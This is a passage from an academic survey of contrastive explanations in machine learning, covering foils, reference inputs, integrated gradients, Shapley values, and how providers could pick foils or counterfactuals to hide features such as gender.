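The contrastive sets defined above allow a change to any other class. Ignatiev and colleagues call these "basic" and distinguish them from "targeted" ones, which lead to a named foil. Finding a targeted set takes three steps:

1. Let every feature take any value, and check that the foil is possible.
2. Return one feature to its original value. If the foil is still possible, keep that feature fixed. Otherwise, leave it free.
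3. Repeat for the remaining features. Those still free at the end form the explanation.

When the foil is accountant, we can fix "medical", "surgery" and "teeth" in turn, because "audit" would still outscore them. If we fix "audit" as absent, the model can no longer predict accountant, so the result is {audit}. When the foil is surgeon, the result is {teeth}.

The duality with ordinary abductive explanations holds only for basic explanations. The only targeted explanation for "surgeon" is {teeth}, so the minimal hitting set is also {teeth}. But keeping "teeth" guarantees only that the output won't be "surgeon", not that it will be "dentist", since adding "audit" still gives "accountant". *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) suggests a way around this. To explain why a patient has disease type 2 rather than type 0, it merges types 1 and 2 into a new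 class, "not type 0", so any change that takes the patient out of this class must produce type 0. With only two classes, targeted and basic explanations are the same, and the duality holds again.

The choice of foil matters most when some mistakes are worse than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a stop sign. The nearest other class is "no passing", which would be a fairly harmless mistake, but mistaking the sign for a 60 km/h limit could be fatal. A search for the smallest change that alters the prediction would stop at "no passing" and never examine the speed limit.

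Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch to the chosen foil, then looks for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that cannot cause that switch. For each candidate run, a solver calculates how low and how high each class's score could go if those pixels changed by up to a set amount. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest for "60 km/h", these changes cannot cause the switch. This is a *semifactual* explanation, which has the form "even if these features changed, the foil would not win". The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or changes to other pixels. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, it doesn't exclude a switch to "no passing" either.

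### Cost and guarantees

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) recounts earlier proofs that finding the smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard for decision trees, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and harder still for neural networks. Contrastive explanations can be much easier to find. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that for a tree with yes-or-no features, the time to find them all grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of features. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) therefore recommends finding the contrastive explanations first and computing their hitting sets. Computing hitting sets is also NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it.

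*DASH* (2026) notes that finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for neural networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that replaces negative values with zero. A solver may find a valid counterfactual early and then spend most of its time proving that none is nearer. Stopping the solver at that point gives a small change, but not necessarily the smallest.

Another weakness is that a contrastive explanation lists features that can change the prediction, but doesn't guarantee that changing them will. The explanation {teeth} doesn't specify what value "teeth" should take, or which other features must stay the same. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) propose a version that guarantees the change. It lists the features to alter, with their new values, and the features that must keep their old values. The remaining features can then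 take any values without restoring the original class.

In the biography, deleting "teeth" guarantees that the output isn't "dentist" as long as "surgery" stays, because surgeon then leads dentist by 2 points whether or not "medical" is present. Deleting "surgery" as well makes the two classes tie. Adding "audit" guarantees that the output isn't "dentist" even without "surgery", because 7 points is more than dentist or surgeon can reach. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally changed no more features than popular methods that return a single altered input.

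A guarantee about today's model may not hold after the model is updated. An applicant who spends a year clearing a debt may by then face a retrained classifier with different requirements. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) presents a method that searches for counterfactuals the model classifies with high confidence and little uncertainty, and gives a probabilistic guarantee that they will remain valid after such updates.

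### Distance, plausibility and ties

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures change. Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by earning £20,000 more, or by earning £2,000 more and saving an extra £500. The first change is smaller by *Hamming distance*, which counts the features that differ, but the second is smaller if one adds up the amounts. If the features have different units, someone also has to decide how much income is equivalent to a year of employment. MiCE counts inserted, deleted and replaced words, so replacing "good" with "decent" counts as the same amount of change as replacing it with "awful".

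No distance measure shows which changes are possible for the person. *DASH* describes the usual remedy of restricting the search. For example, an applicant's age may only increase, and features such as location may have to stay fixed.

The altered input may also be one that would never occur, so the model's output for it may reveal little about how the model treats real cases. Dhurandhar and colleagues address this problem with the autoencoder, and Ross and colleagues with an editor trained on real text. Neither remedy is always available. Dhurandhar and colleagues had too few brain scans to train an autoencoder, and they didn't use one for the invoices because they considered every combination of values reasonable. Logic-based methods are especially prone to the problem because by default they consider every combination of feature values, including a retired five-year-old. The usual solution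 is to add rules about which combinations can occur, but someone has to write those rules or learn them from data.

Often several equally small changes would alter the prediction. In the biography, deleting "teeth" and adding "audit" each change one word, and an explanation that mentions only one leaves out the other. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those people had made to the same 76 film reviews. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that the people had changed. The low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because the people were trying to change the true sentiment rather than the classifier's output. Ross and colleagues take it as a sign that one text can have several informative edits.

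One solution is to report all the nearest changes. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva define such an explanation. For the biography, it would be "if 'teeth' were missing or 'audit' were present". The list can become exponentially long, or infinite if features take continuous values.

Another solution is to score each feature by the fraction of abductive explanations that include it. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, study automata, simple machines that read a string letter by letter and accept or reject it. One automaton rejects "accc" but would accept "bccc" or "abcd", so the contrastive explanations are the first letter alone, or the second and fourth together. The abductive explanations are the first and second letters, or the first and fourth. The first letter appears in both abductive explanations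 and scores 1, the second and fourth score ½ each, and the third scores 0. This turns a collection of minimal sets back into a feature attribution, but it requires finding all the abductive explanations, and there can be exponentially many. Like the basic explanations above, it treats every other output alike.

### The overlap with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A counterfactual is also a slightly altered input with a different output, so it may only exploit a weakness in the model without explaining anything. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, hold that any contrastive explanation in the logical sense represents an adversarial example, with distance measured by the number of features changed.

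Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish their method from ordinary adversarial attacks, which add and remove features freely. A pertinent negative can only add features, and a pertinent positive can only keep existing ones. These limits make the result easier to interpret, but a few added pixels can still fool a classifier. Ross and colleagues instead distinguish adversarial from contrastive edits by their purpose. An adversarial edit is meant to cause an error, so it must leave the true label unchanged, whereas a contrastive edit may or may not change the true label.

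That seems the better reply, because a change can explain the old output whether or not the new output is correct. The film review with its rating lowered to 4/10 was still full of praise, so the edit was close to an adversarial example by the usual definition, but it also revealed that the classifier relied on ratings.

Ignatiev and colleagues found something similar with a classifier that separated real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the image altered the output. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier had learned to use them to tell the two apart, though no person would think that such a pixel makes a digit fake.

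## Reference inputs as unstated comparisons

Like counterfactuals, many feature attributions compare the input with a reference input. The credits explain why the input got its score rather than the reference's score, even if the user only asked "why this score?"

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced *integrated gradients*, one of the best-known methods of this kind, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They start from the idea that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The reference input represents the case without the cause.

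If F is the score, x the input and r the reference, the method moves from r to x in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

credit of feature i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point r + α(x − r)] dα

The point is the reference when α is 0 and the input when α is 1. Usually, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example that shows why the gradient at the input isn't enough. The score F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x no credit, although the score would be 0 if x were 0. With a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is ½, so x gets a credit of 2 × ½ = 1. With a reference of 1, x gets no credit, because the score is 1 at both the reference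 and the input.

In both cases the credit equals F(x) − F(r). With any number of features, the credits add up to this difference, a property called *completeness*.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero, such as a black image. The credits then add up to roughly F(x), so one can read them without mentioning the reference. This is convenient, but it hides the comparison. A reference can also score near zero without being neutral. Someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was exactly zero, but if that picture were the reference, the credits would partly reflect what was in it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the reference to contain no signal.

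They justified the method with axioms that they thought only it satisfied. Other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected versions. But the axioms only specify how to divide the difference between two scores, not which reference to use.

### Shapley values

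Shapley values divide the same difference in another way. With a single reference, the calculation has four steps:

1. Start with every feature at its reference value.
2. Switch the features to their values in the input, one at a time, in some order.
3. Record how much the score changes at each switch.
4. Repeat for every possible order, and average the changes for each feature.

These credits also add up to F(x) − F(r), but the two methods can disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole line. Shapley values give each number ½, because the score rises only once both numbers have been switched to their input values, and either can be switched last. If we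 change the reference to (1, 0), both methods give all the credit to the second number.

### One score with two references

The two methods agree on any score that is a weighted sum of the features, where each credit is the feature's weight times its difference from the reference. Take the score 3a − 2b + c and the input (1, 1, 1), which scores 2:

| Reference (a, b, c) | Score of the reference | Credit for a | Credit for b | Credit for c | Total |
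|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

*a* is the most important feature with the first reference but gets no credit with the second, because its value there is the same as in the input. In integrated gradients, this makes the factor (xᵢ − rᵢ) zero. In the Shapley calculation, switching *a* from 1 to 1 changes nothing, whatever order the features are switched in. Both arguments work for any model, not just a weighted sum, as long as there is a single reference.

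The credit for *c* changes sign. Raising *c* always raises the score, but the input has less *c* than the second reference, so *c* helps explain why the input scores lower.

Both rows are correct. *a* still has the largest weight in the model, but it can't explain why one input scores 2 and the other 6 if both have the same amount of it. Likewise, syphilis couldn't explain the difference between Smith and Jones when both had it.

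### Setting the foil and the reference separately

In a classifier, the foil determines which score to divide and the reference determines which input to compare. If the logits are weighted sums, a feature's credit is the product of two differences:

(weight for the fact − weight for the foil) × (value in the input − value in the reference)

The credit is zero if either difference is zero. The three-word biography ("medical", "surgery", "teeth") shows both cases. Its earlier credits assumed an empty text as the reference. The last two rows below use a biography that contains only "surgery":

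| Foil | Reference | medical | surgery | teeth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | empty text | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| surgeon | empty text | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| accountant | "surgery" | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| surgeon | "surgery" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Changing the foil to surgeon removes the credit for "medical", as before, while changing the reference removes the credit for "surgery", because the input and the new reference both contain that word.

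An attribution can also credit the absence of a word (a pertinent negative), but only if the reference contains that word. For example, if the reference contains "audit", which adds 7 to the accountant logit, then the absence of "audit" from the input gets a credit of (0 − 7) × (0 − 1) = 7 against accountant.

### Comparing one case with a group

Most Shapley methods for tabular data use a group of references instead of one. KernelSHAP, a popular example, fills in absent features with values from the data. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that each feature's resulting credit is the average of the credits it gets with each reference in the group.

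They illustrate the effect of the group with an imaginary program that helps a moving company to hire. It recommends only men who are good lifters. The table works out the credits for one such man against each type of applicant:

| Reference | Share of applicants | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, not a good lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| man, not a good lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
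| man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The program requires both features and never recommends a woman, but lifting gets nine times as much credit as being male because 90 per cent of the applicants are men. If every combination of features has equal weight in the reference group, each feature gets 0.375.

The first row also depends on the program's output for a woman who is a good lifter, though the data contain none. The method needs this output because it switches the features one at a time from a woman who is a poor lifter to a man who is a good one. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that a model's outputs for such combinations affect the credits even though it has learned little about them. They cite an experiment in which researchers exploited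 this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial combinations that KernelSHAP uses.

Filling in absent features only with values that occur together with the known ones avoids unrealistic mixtures, but it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the program recommends every man and no women. All the good lifters in the data are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man, and each feature gets 0.05. Merrick and Taly consider this a flaw. Kumar and colleagues, who call the choice of whether to fill in features this way a catch-22, point out that others see it as a way to detect features that stand in for a protected one such as gender.

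Kumar and colleagues also examine the comparison that a reference group implies. With the usual group, Shapley values explain why the model gave this score rather than its average score. The average is a foil in the broad sense of an alternative value, but it may be a value that no real case could have. The average output of the first hiring program is 0.5, although every applicant scores either 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this "expected" value may not be what anyone who understands the situation would expect. Their argument is conceptual, but it seems right for many decisions. Someone who was refused a loan is more likely to think of the people who got loans than of an average over all applicants.

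Merrick and Taly therefore recommend choosing the group to fit the question. For example, a student who wants to know why an essay got a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays. They tested this on a model trained on real loan data to predict default. One high-income applicant had a score of 0.28 and failed to get a loan, under a rule that accepted 15 per cent of applications:

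| Reference group | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt relative to income | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts got the most credit in both comparisons. But debt, credit score and income, which seemed irrelevant in the first comparison, accounted for about a third of the total in the second. Since 85 per cent of applicants were unsuccessful, the first comparison mostly explains how this applicant differs from other people who didn't get a loan.

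### References for images

A black image is a common reference for image classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) apply integrated gradients with this reference to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The black parts of a killer whale got no credit because they matched the reference. Changing the reference to another colour only moves the problem to objects of that colour.

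They give a medical example of the same problem. If zero represents a missing blood sugar reading, as may seem natural in a table of health data, the method would give an actual level of zero no credit for the model's prediction of high risk, even though that level would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives. The image that differs most from the original in every pixel solves the colour problem, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence. A blurred copy gives more credit to fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random references reduces this problem, and *expected gradients* averages over real images from the training data.

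To compare the references, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels with the most credit and measured how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Because the test has to replace the removed pixels with something, it also uses a reference, and it may favour attributions that use the same one. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best reference.

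### References for text

An absent word is even harder to define. Sundararajan and colleagues represented it with an all-zero embedding, which they admitted doesn't correspond to any valid text. They argued that this works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes this for the usual kind of language model, which generates text from left to right and never learns to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. It describes a different kind, trained to predict tokens hidden by a mask token. Such a model learns to treat the mask as missing information, so the mask is a sensible reference. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also replaces words with a mask and maintains that this avoids unnatural inputs. That is doubtful for models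 trained without masks, because "He is a [MASK] hand" is itself an unnatural input for them.

Another approach compares a prompt with other real prompts. *XU-RS* (2026) applies expected gradients to a measure of a language model's uncertainty, using 256 training prompts as references for one model and three sets of 1,024 for another. It then checks the highest-ranked token by setting its embedding to zero, so the check uses a different reference from the explanation.

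Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the same place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one given the rest of the prompt:

score = log { P(response | prompt) / Σ P(response | prompt with token t instead) × P(t | rest of the prompt) }

The sum is over all tokens t in the vocabulary, including the original one. Suppose a prompt contains "dog", and the response has a probability of 0.6. The rest of the prompt makes "dog" 50 per cent likely, "cat" 30 per cent and "puppy" 20 per cent, and the response would have a probability of 0.2 after "cat" and 0.5 after "puppy". The weighted average is 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.46, so "dog" scores log(0.6 / 0.46) = 0.27. A negative score means the response would be more probable if the token were unknown.

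Shilpika and colleagues tried this method on eight small models with seven prompts. On six of the models, they tested its faithfulness against five other methods, and it usually did better or about as well. It takes a lot of computation because the model has to process the text again for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so they suggest using only the most probable replacements.

Although they describe the method as parameter-free and the user doesn't have to choose a reference, the model's own expectations about the prompt serve as one and strongly affect the score. Because the average includes the original token, the score can never exceed minus the logarithm of that token's probability. If the rest of the prompt made "dog" 99 per cent likely, its score could be at most about 0.01, even if the response were impossible after any other word. Replacing "dog" with a mask could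 give it a great deal of credit. So this method shows what a word adds to the rest of the prompt, whereas masking shows how much the response depends on that word being there.

Researchers face the same choice with DNA models, which need a reference sequence, and with molecules, where they can swap in a realistic fragment instead of blanking out atoms.

### When Shapley methods disagree about the same model

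Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, tested whether different Shapley methods agree in practice. For each of ten proteins, they trained models to distinguish compounds known to act on it from randomly chosen ones, using 2,048 yes-or-no features of chemical structure. The predictions were almost all correct. They then explained each type of model with KernelSHAP and with a method designed for that type:

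| Model | Specialised method | Agreement with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | TreeSHAP | correlation of 0.97 |
| Neural network | DeepSHAP | low |
| Support vector machine, two versions | SVERAD and SVETA, both exact | low |

KernelSHAP's credits for the neural network had a correlation of about 0.75 with its credits for the support vector machines. This was higher than their correlation with DeepSHAP's credits for the same neural network.

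The choice of reference probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP all fill in absent features from the training data, yet KernelSHAP agreed closely with TreeSHAP and not with DeepSHAP. Different samples of training compounds could account for part of the gap. Lamens and Bajorath suspect random sampling and approximations that hadn't converged, which is plausible because 2,048 features have far too many combinations to test.

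For the support vector machines, the methods may also have explained different outputs. *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models* describes SVETA as dividing a compound's distance from the boundary between the classes, whereas the tree method divides a probability. To isolate the effect of the reference, one would have to keep the model, output and method the same and change only the reference compounds.

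The methods agreed better on which features were useful. When Lamens and Bajorath removed the lowest-ranked features and retrained the models, accuracy held up until about 2,000 of the 2,048 features were gone, whichever method ranked them.

### Averaging, stating or matching the reference

Averaging over references prevents one arbitrary value from deciding which features get no credit, but credits with opposite signs can cancel out. If half the references in the 3a − 2b + c example had *c* = 0 and half had *c* = 2, the credits for *c* would be 1 and −1, which average to 0. Merrick and Taly found this kind of cancellation in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average credit of only 3, although it had the largest credit in absolute value in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons.

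The average also needs enough references to be precise. With 100, the estimated credit for the hour was −10, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −36 to 15. For images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that expected gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background.

Merrick and Taly suggest grouping the references that produce similar credits and averaging within each group. They did this for a model's prediction that a well-educated person was unlikely to have a high income. More than half of the references were similar people with low predictions, and no feature got much credit against them. The overall average hid two other patterns. Against 4 per cent of the references, the main explanation was the person's lack of capital gains, and against another 2 per cent it was education.

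Stating the reference takes little effort. *DeltaTrace* clearly states that it replaces the chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text token and leaves the others alone, and it notes that the unchanged tokens have no difference to explain. By contrast, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports only that it used a software library's default reference for integrated gradients, so readers have to look up which input the credits are measured against.

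Matching the reference to the question gives the most relevant answer, as the loan example shows. But people can also choose a reference, like a foil, to hide something. For example, an employer could compare the successful mover only with other men, and then being male would get no credit.

Even with a well-matched reference, credits don't show which changes would raise a score. Kumar and colleagues point out that a feature's Shapley value averages many effects, only one of which is the effect of changing that feature alone. In their example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², and both x and the score average 0 across the population. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and x gets a credit of 2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the maximum, but the person might take the credit to mean that a higher x would raise it.

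## Which foil to choose

With 27 possible foils for each occupational biography, someone has to decide which one an explanation will use. Suppose a company's program recommends one of four jobs to each applicant by adding up contributions from three features. One applicant is a woman with office experience and a statistics degree:

| Feature | Administrator | Receptionist | Analyst | Driver | Administrator minus receptionist | Administrator minus analyst | Administrator minus driver |
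|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office experience | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistics degree | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Being a woman | 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 7 | 6 | 5 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The program recommends administrator, with a probability of 67 per cent. Receptionist gets 24 per cent, analyst 9 per cent and driver almost nothing. For a man, the third row would be all zeros. A man with the same experience and degree would get logits of 5, 4, 6 and 1, and the program would recommend analyst. Gender therefore changed the recommendation, but it gets no credit when the foil is receptionist.

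### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to use the alternative the user names, since that answers the question they asked. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) recommends this for software agents. But people can only name alternatives they know about. If the applicant hasn't heard of the analyst vacancy, she might ask why the program preferred administrator to receptionist, and an accurate answer would leave out her gender.

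When the user names no foil, van der Waa and colleagues use the runner-up, the class the model ranks second. This shows which features put the predicted class ahead of its closest competitor, but here the runner-up is again receptionist. The runner-up also means little when the model is confident. Eriksson and colleagues looked separately at bird photographs in which the second class had a probability below 10 per cent. In these, its probability averaged about 1 per cent and was often below 0.1 per cent, much closer to that of the third class than to that of the first. In such cases a slight change to the image could make a different class the runner-up.

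If the model has made a mistake, the correct label is a natural foil. Eriksson and colleagues suggest using it even for confident predictions, and the alternative tokens in the study of language model failures described earlier were chosen on a similar principle. But this foil can mislead when the model scored the correct class far below the one it predicted. Suppose the correct recommendation for the applicant was driver. Her gender gets the most credit against that foil, but without its effect the program would recommend analyst, and driver would still come last.

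Using the class nearest in meaning as the foil helps when ordinary explanations are too general. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), explaining "Alaskan malamute" on its own produced something closer to a generic dog, and contrasting it with "Siberian husky" gave a better explanation. But classes that seem similar to people may not be the ones the model confuses. If a classifier mistook malamutes for snowmobiles because photographs of both contain snow, a contrast with huskies could hide the problem, since huskies also appear in snow. *CASE* instead uses counts of the model's confusions on held-out examples, but those counts describe a whole class and may not fit a particular input.

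An auditor worried about one feature can look for the foil with the largest contrastive shift, which is how Jacovi and colleagues found the effect of gender on paralegal against attorney. For the applicant, replacing "woman" with "man" gives a shift of 0.61 against analyst, 0.02 against driver and 0 against receptionist, so the auditor would choose analyst. This is a good way to find a problem but not to estimate how common it is, because the largest of 27 shifts may be an exception. If the estimates are noisy, the largest will also tend to be an overestimate.

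Finally, one can avoid choosing a single foil by combining all the alternatives, as the probability-weighted contrast does. Eriksson and colleagues found that its heatmaps looked the same as ordinary ones when one class dominated. They think this is because many unlikely classes, with similar small weights, cancel each other out. A user who wanted to know how the model told two species apart would then get an ordinary explanation labeled as contrastive.

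### Does a good explanation depend on the foil?

Since these rules can give different explanations of the same prediction, a critic might argue that none of the explanations is reliable:

1. If the model, the input and the output stay the same, a good explanation of the output should stay the same too.
2. A contrastive explanation changes with the foil.
3. Therefore contrastive explanations are not good explanations.

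It is reasonable to expect repeated answers to one question to agree, but changing the foil changes the question. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) gives the example of leaves that turn yellow in November. Someone might ask why they turn yellow in November rather than January, or why they turn yellow rather than blue. The first answer would be about the weather and the second about pigments, so they don't contradict each other.

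The applicant's credits don't conflict either. If the attribution method is linear in the output, subtracting the credits against receptionist (0, 1, 0) from those against analyst (3, −4, 3) must give the credits for receptionist against analyst, which are (3, −5, 3).

Disagreement between explanations is more worrying when they answer the same question, and naming a foil wouldn't settle it. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) found that five explanation methods disagreed systematically about the same students and models, and that expert educators then disagreed about which explanations to trust.

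The objection does succeed against explanations that leave the foil unstated. Suppose the applicant hears only that her statistics degree counted in favour of the recommendation and that her gender made no difference. This is true when administrator is compared with receptionist but false when it is compared with analyst, and she can't tell which comparison she has been given. She will probably assume the foil is the job she applied for.

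### Choosing a foil to hide a feature

An employer could exploit this by choosing receptionist as the foil, which removes gender from the explanation even though every number in it is correct. The same method can hide any feature that supports some alternative as much as it supports the fact. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that explanations that highlight some features necessarily withhold others.

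When a decision has two outcomes, there is only one possible foil, but the provider of an explanation can still have considerable freedom in choosing among counterfactuals. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compared the counterfactuals that different algorithms produced for one unsuccessful loan applicant. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank could pick whichever suited it and still give a technically correct explanation. Goethals and colleagues note that this variety can be useful when both sides want the same thing, as when a company debugs its own model, but it becomes dangerous when the provider has something to hide.

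Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not come first under the provider's own ranking rule. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

- an income of €28,000 and being a man;
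- an income of €26,000, a permanent contract and being a year older.

The first alters two features and the second alters three, so a lender that prefers fewer changes should report the first. But after seeing both, the lender can claim to rank them by overall distance instead. With the features rescaled, the second is slightly closer, at 1.025 compared with 1.044, so the lender can report it without mentioning gender.

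Hinns and colleagues also simulated an audit, using a dataset of people's incomes. The provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases were all consistent with the claim, and only 8 of the first 100 contradicted it. Measures of quality didn't reliably reveal the manipulation either. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs with and without a ban on altering sensitive features, the explanations produced under the ban changed fewer features on average.

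With more than two classes, the provider can also choose the foil. An auditor would have to check whether the provider fixed the rule for choosing it before seeing the explanations.

### When nobody names a foil

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* points out that even an unnamed foil usually includes only some of the outcomes that didn't happen. A system can therefore start by excluding alternatives that make no sense as foils.

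Winikoff does this for agents that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. A valid foil is an action that the agent could have taken in place of the fact. In practice, the two actions must belong to different options at some choice in the agent's plan, and each must be a possible first step of its option. Suppose an agent picks up its staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Going to the coffee shop is a valid foil, but paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to go there first.

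The full explanation of why the agent picked up its own card has six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the foil is borrowing someone else's card, only two remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the user names no foil, Winikoff takes the union of the explanations for all valid foils. The union can be as long as the full explanation, as it is here, because under Winikoff's rules all six factors help explain why the agent didn't go to the shop.

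*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) also defines a set of foils for cases where the user leaves the foil out. For feature attributions, there are several ways to combine such a set. Applied to the job applicant, they give:

| Combination of the three foils | Office experience | Statistics degree | Being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | included | included | included |
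| Plain average | 2 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| Probability-weighted average | 0.81 | −0.34 | 0.81 |
| Worst case (largest credit, ignoring sign) | 3 | −4 | 5 |

The union includes gender but doesn't show which foil it matters for. The plain average counts driver as much as receptionist, although driver had almost no chance, and it nearly hides how strongly the degree favoured analyst. In the weighted average, receptionist has 73 per cent of the weight, so gender's credit falls to 0.81. The worst case is the safest of these for an audit, because no choice of foil can give gender more credit. But the worst-case value of 5 comes from driver, where gender didn't affect which of the two jobs ranked higher. Taking the worst case by contrastive shift would direct the auditor to analyst instead.

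None of these combinations answers the applicant's own question as well as a single comparison with the job she wanted.

### Predicting the foil a user has in mind

A wrong guess about the foil can make an explanation worse. In Winikoff's survey, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one in a scenario about a robot flipping a pancake. The contrastive explanation said why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that people hadn't expected the robot to toss it.

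Herbold and colleagues try to predict the foil in homes and offices where rules control the devices. If the air conditioning comes on, the user may have expected a different rule to turn on a fan. Their system scores each rule on four things:

- how many conditions it shares with the rule that fired;
- whether this user created it;
- how often it fires;
- how often the system has explained it before.

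For example, if the fan rule requires a hot, occupied room and the air-conditioning rule also requires a summer month, the rules share two of three conditions, so their similarity is ⅔. The system uses the rule with the best combined score as the foil. Herbold and colleagues showed in four test scenarios that this is feasible, but the tests don't establish how often the chosen foil is what a user expected.

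In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) learn the foil from people's past choices. They argue that the class closest to the fact in the model may not be the one a person would have chosen. Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. The researchers trained a simple model on the choices of people who had no AI help. The foil was the exercise this model ranked highest, excluding the one the AI suggested.

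They compared this predicted foil with a random one and with the participant's own answer in an experiment with 628 people. Two other groups received no contrastive explanations. In a later test without AI help, the adjusted scores were 47 per cent for the predicted foil, 43 per cent for the participant's own answer and 41 per cent for the random foil. The predicted foil's advantage over the random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and its advantage over the participant's own answer was not significant.

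This is weak evidence that a well-chosen foil matters. Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise was usually a fairly sensible choice, which would have narrowed the gap. People's choices also varied a lot, so a model of the average person often predicts the wrong foil for an individual. The researchers suggest training a model for each user.

### What an explanation should state

A reader can check a contrastive explanation only if it states:

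- the fact and the foil, with the probability of each;
- who chose the foil, by what rule, and whether they fixed the rule in advance;
- which quantity the credits divide, such as the logit difference, and which reference input they assume;
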